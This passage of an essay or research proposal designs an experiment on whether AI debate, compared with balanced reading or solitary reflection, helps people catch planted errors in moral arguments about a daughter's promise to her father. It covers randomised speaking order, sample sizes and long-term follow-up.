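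Researchers could also plant mistakes in one side's opening case, such as a false figure about accidents in the home or a principle that the case contradicts two paragraphs later. The same mistakes would appear in the debate, in the reading and in half of the one-sided advice. Each moral question would then contain something checkable, and the researchers could count how often people noticed. They would have to tell participants about the mistakes at the end.

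Researchers could also borrow Irving and Askell's idea of varying something that everyone agrees is irrelevant. They could give one side a more capable model, and they should randomly decide which debater speaks last, since AI judges favoured whoever spoke second. Whether the system arguing for the promise speaks last doesn't affect how safe the daughter's father is at home, so if people's final answers depended heavily on the order, that would count against debate whatever the right answer was.

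The experiment would need nearly 400 people in each condition, or about 1,550 in all, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 50 to 60 per cent in the share who notice a planted mistake. Participants should also answer again after a week and after six months, with the questions reworded and a new objection to consider. About two-thirds of the participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' first three experiments returned for the follow-up, so with a similar return rate the experiment would need to start with around 2,300 people.

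The comparison between debate and balanced reading would be especially useful. If debate readers noticed more of the planted mistakes, the replies would be working as Irving and colleagues hoped. If they noticed no more mistakes but changed their minds more often, debate would only be a more persuasive way of presenting the same material. And if people who reflected alone did just as well on everything except the facts, it might be better for the daughter to ask an AI system about gas valves and care homes, and then think about the promise herself.
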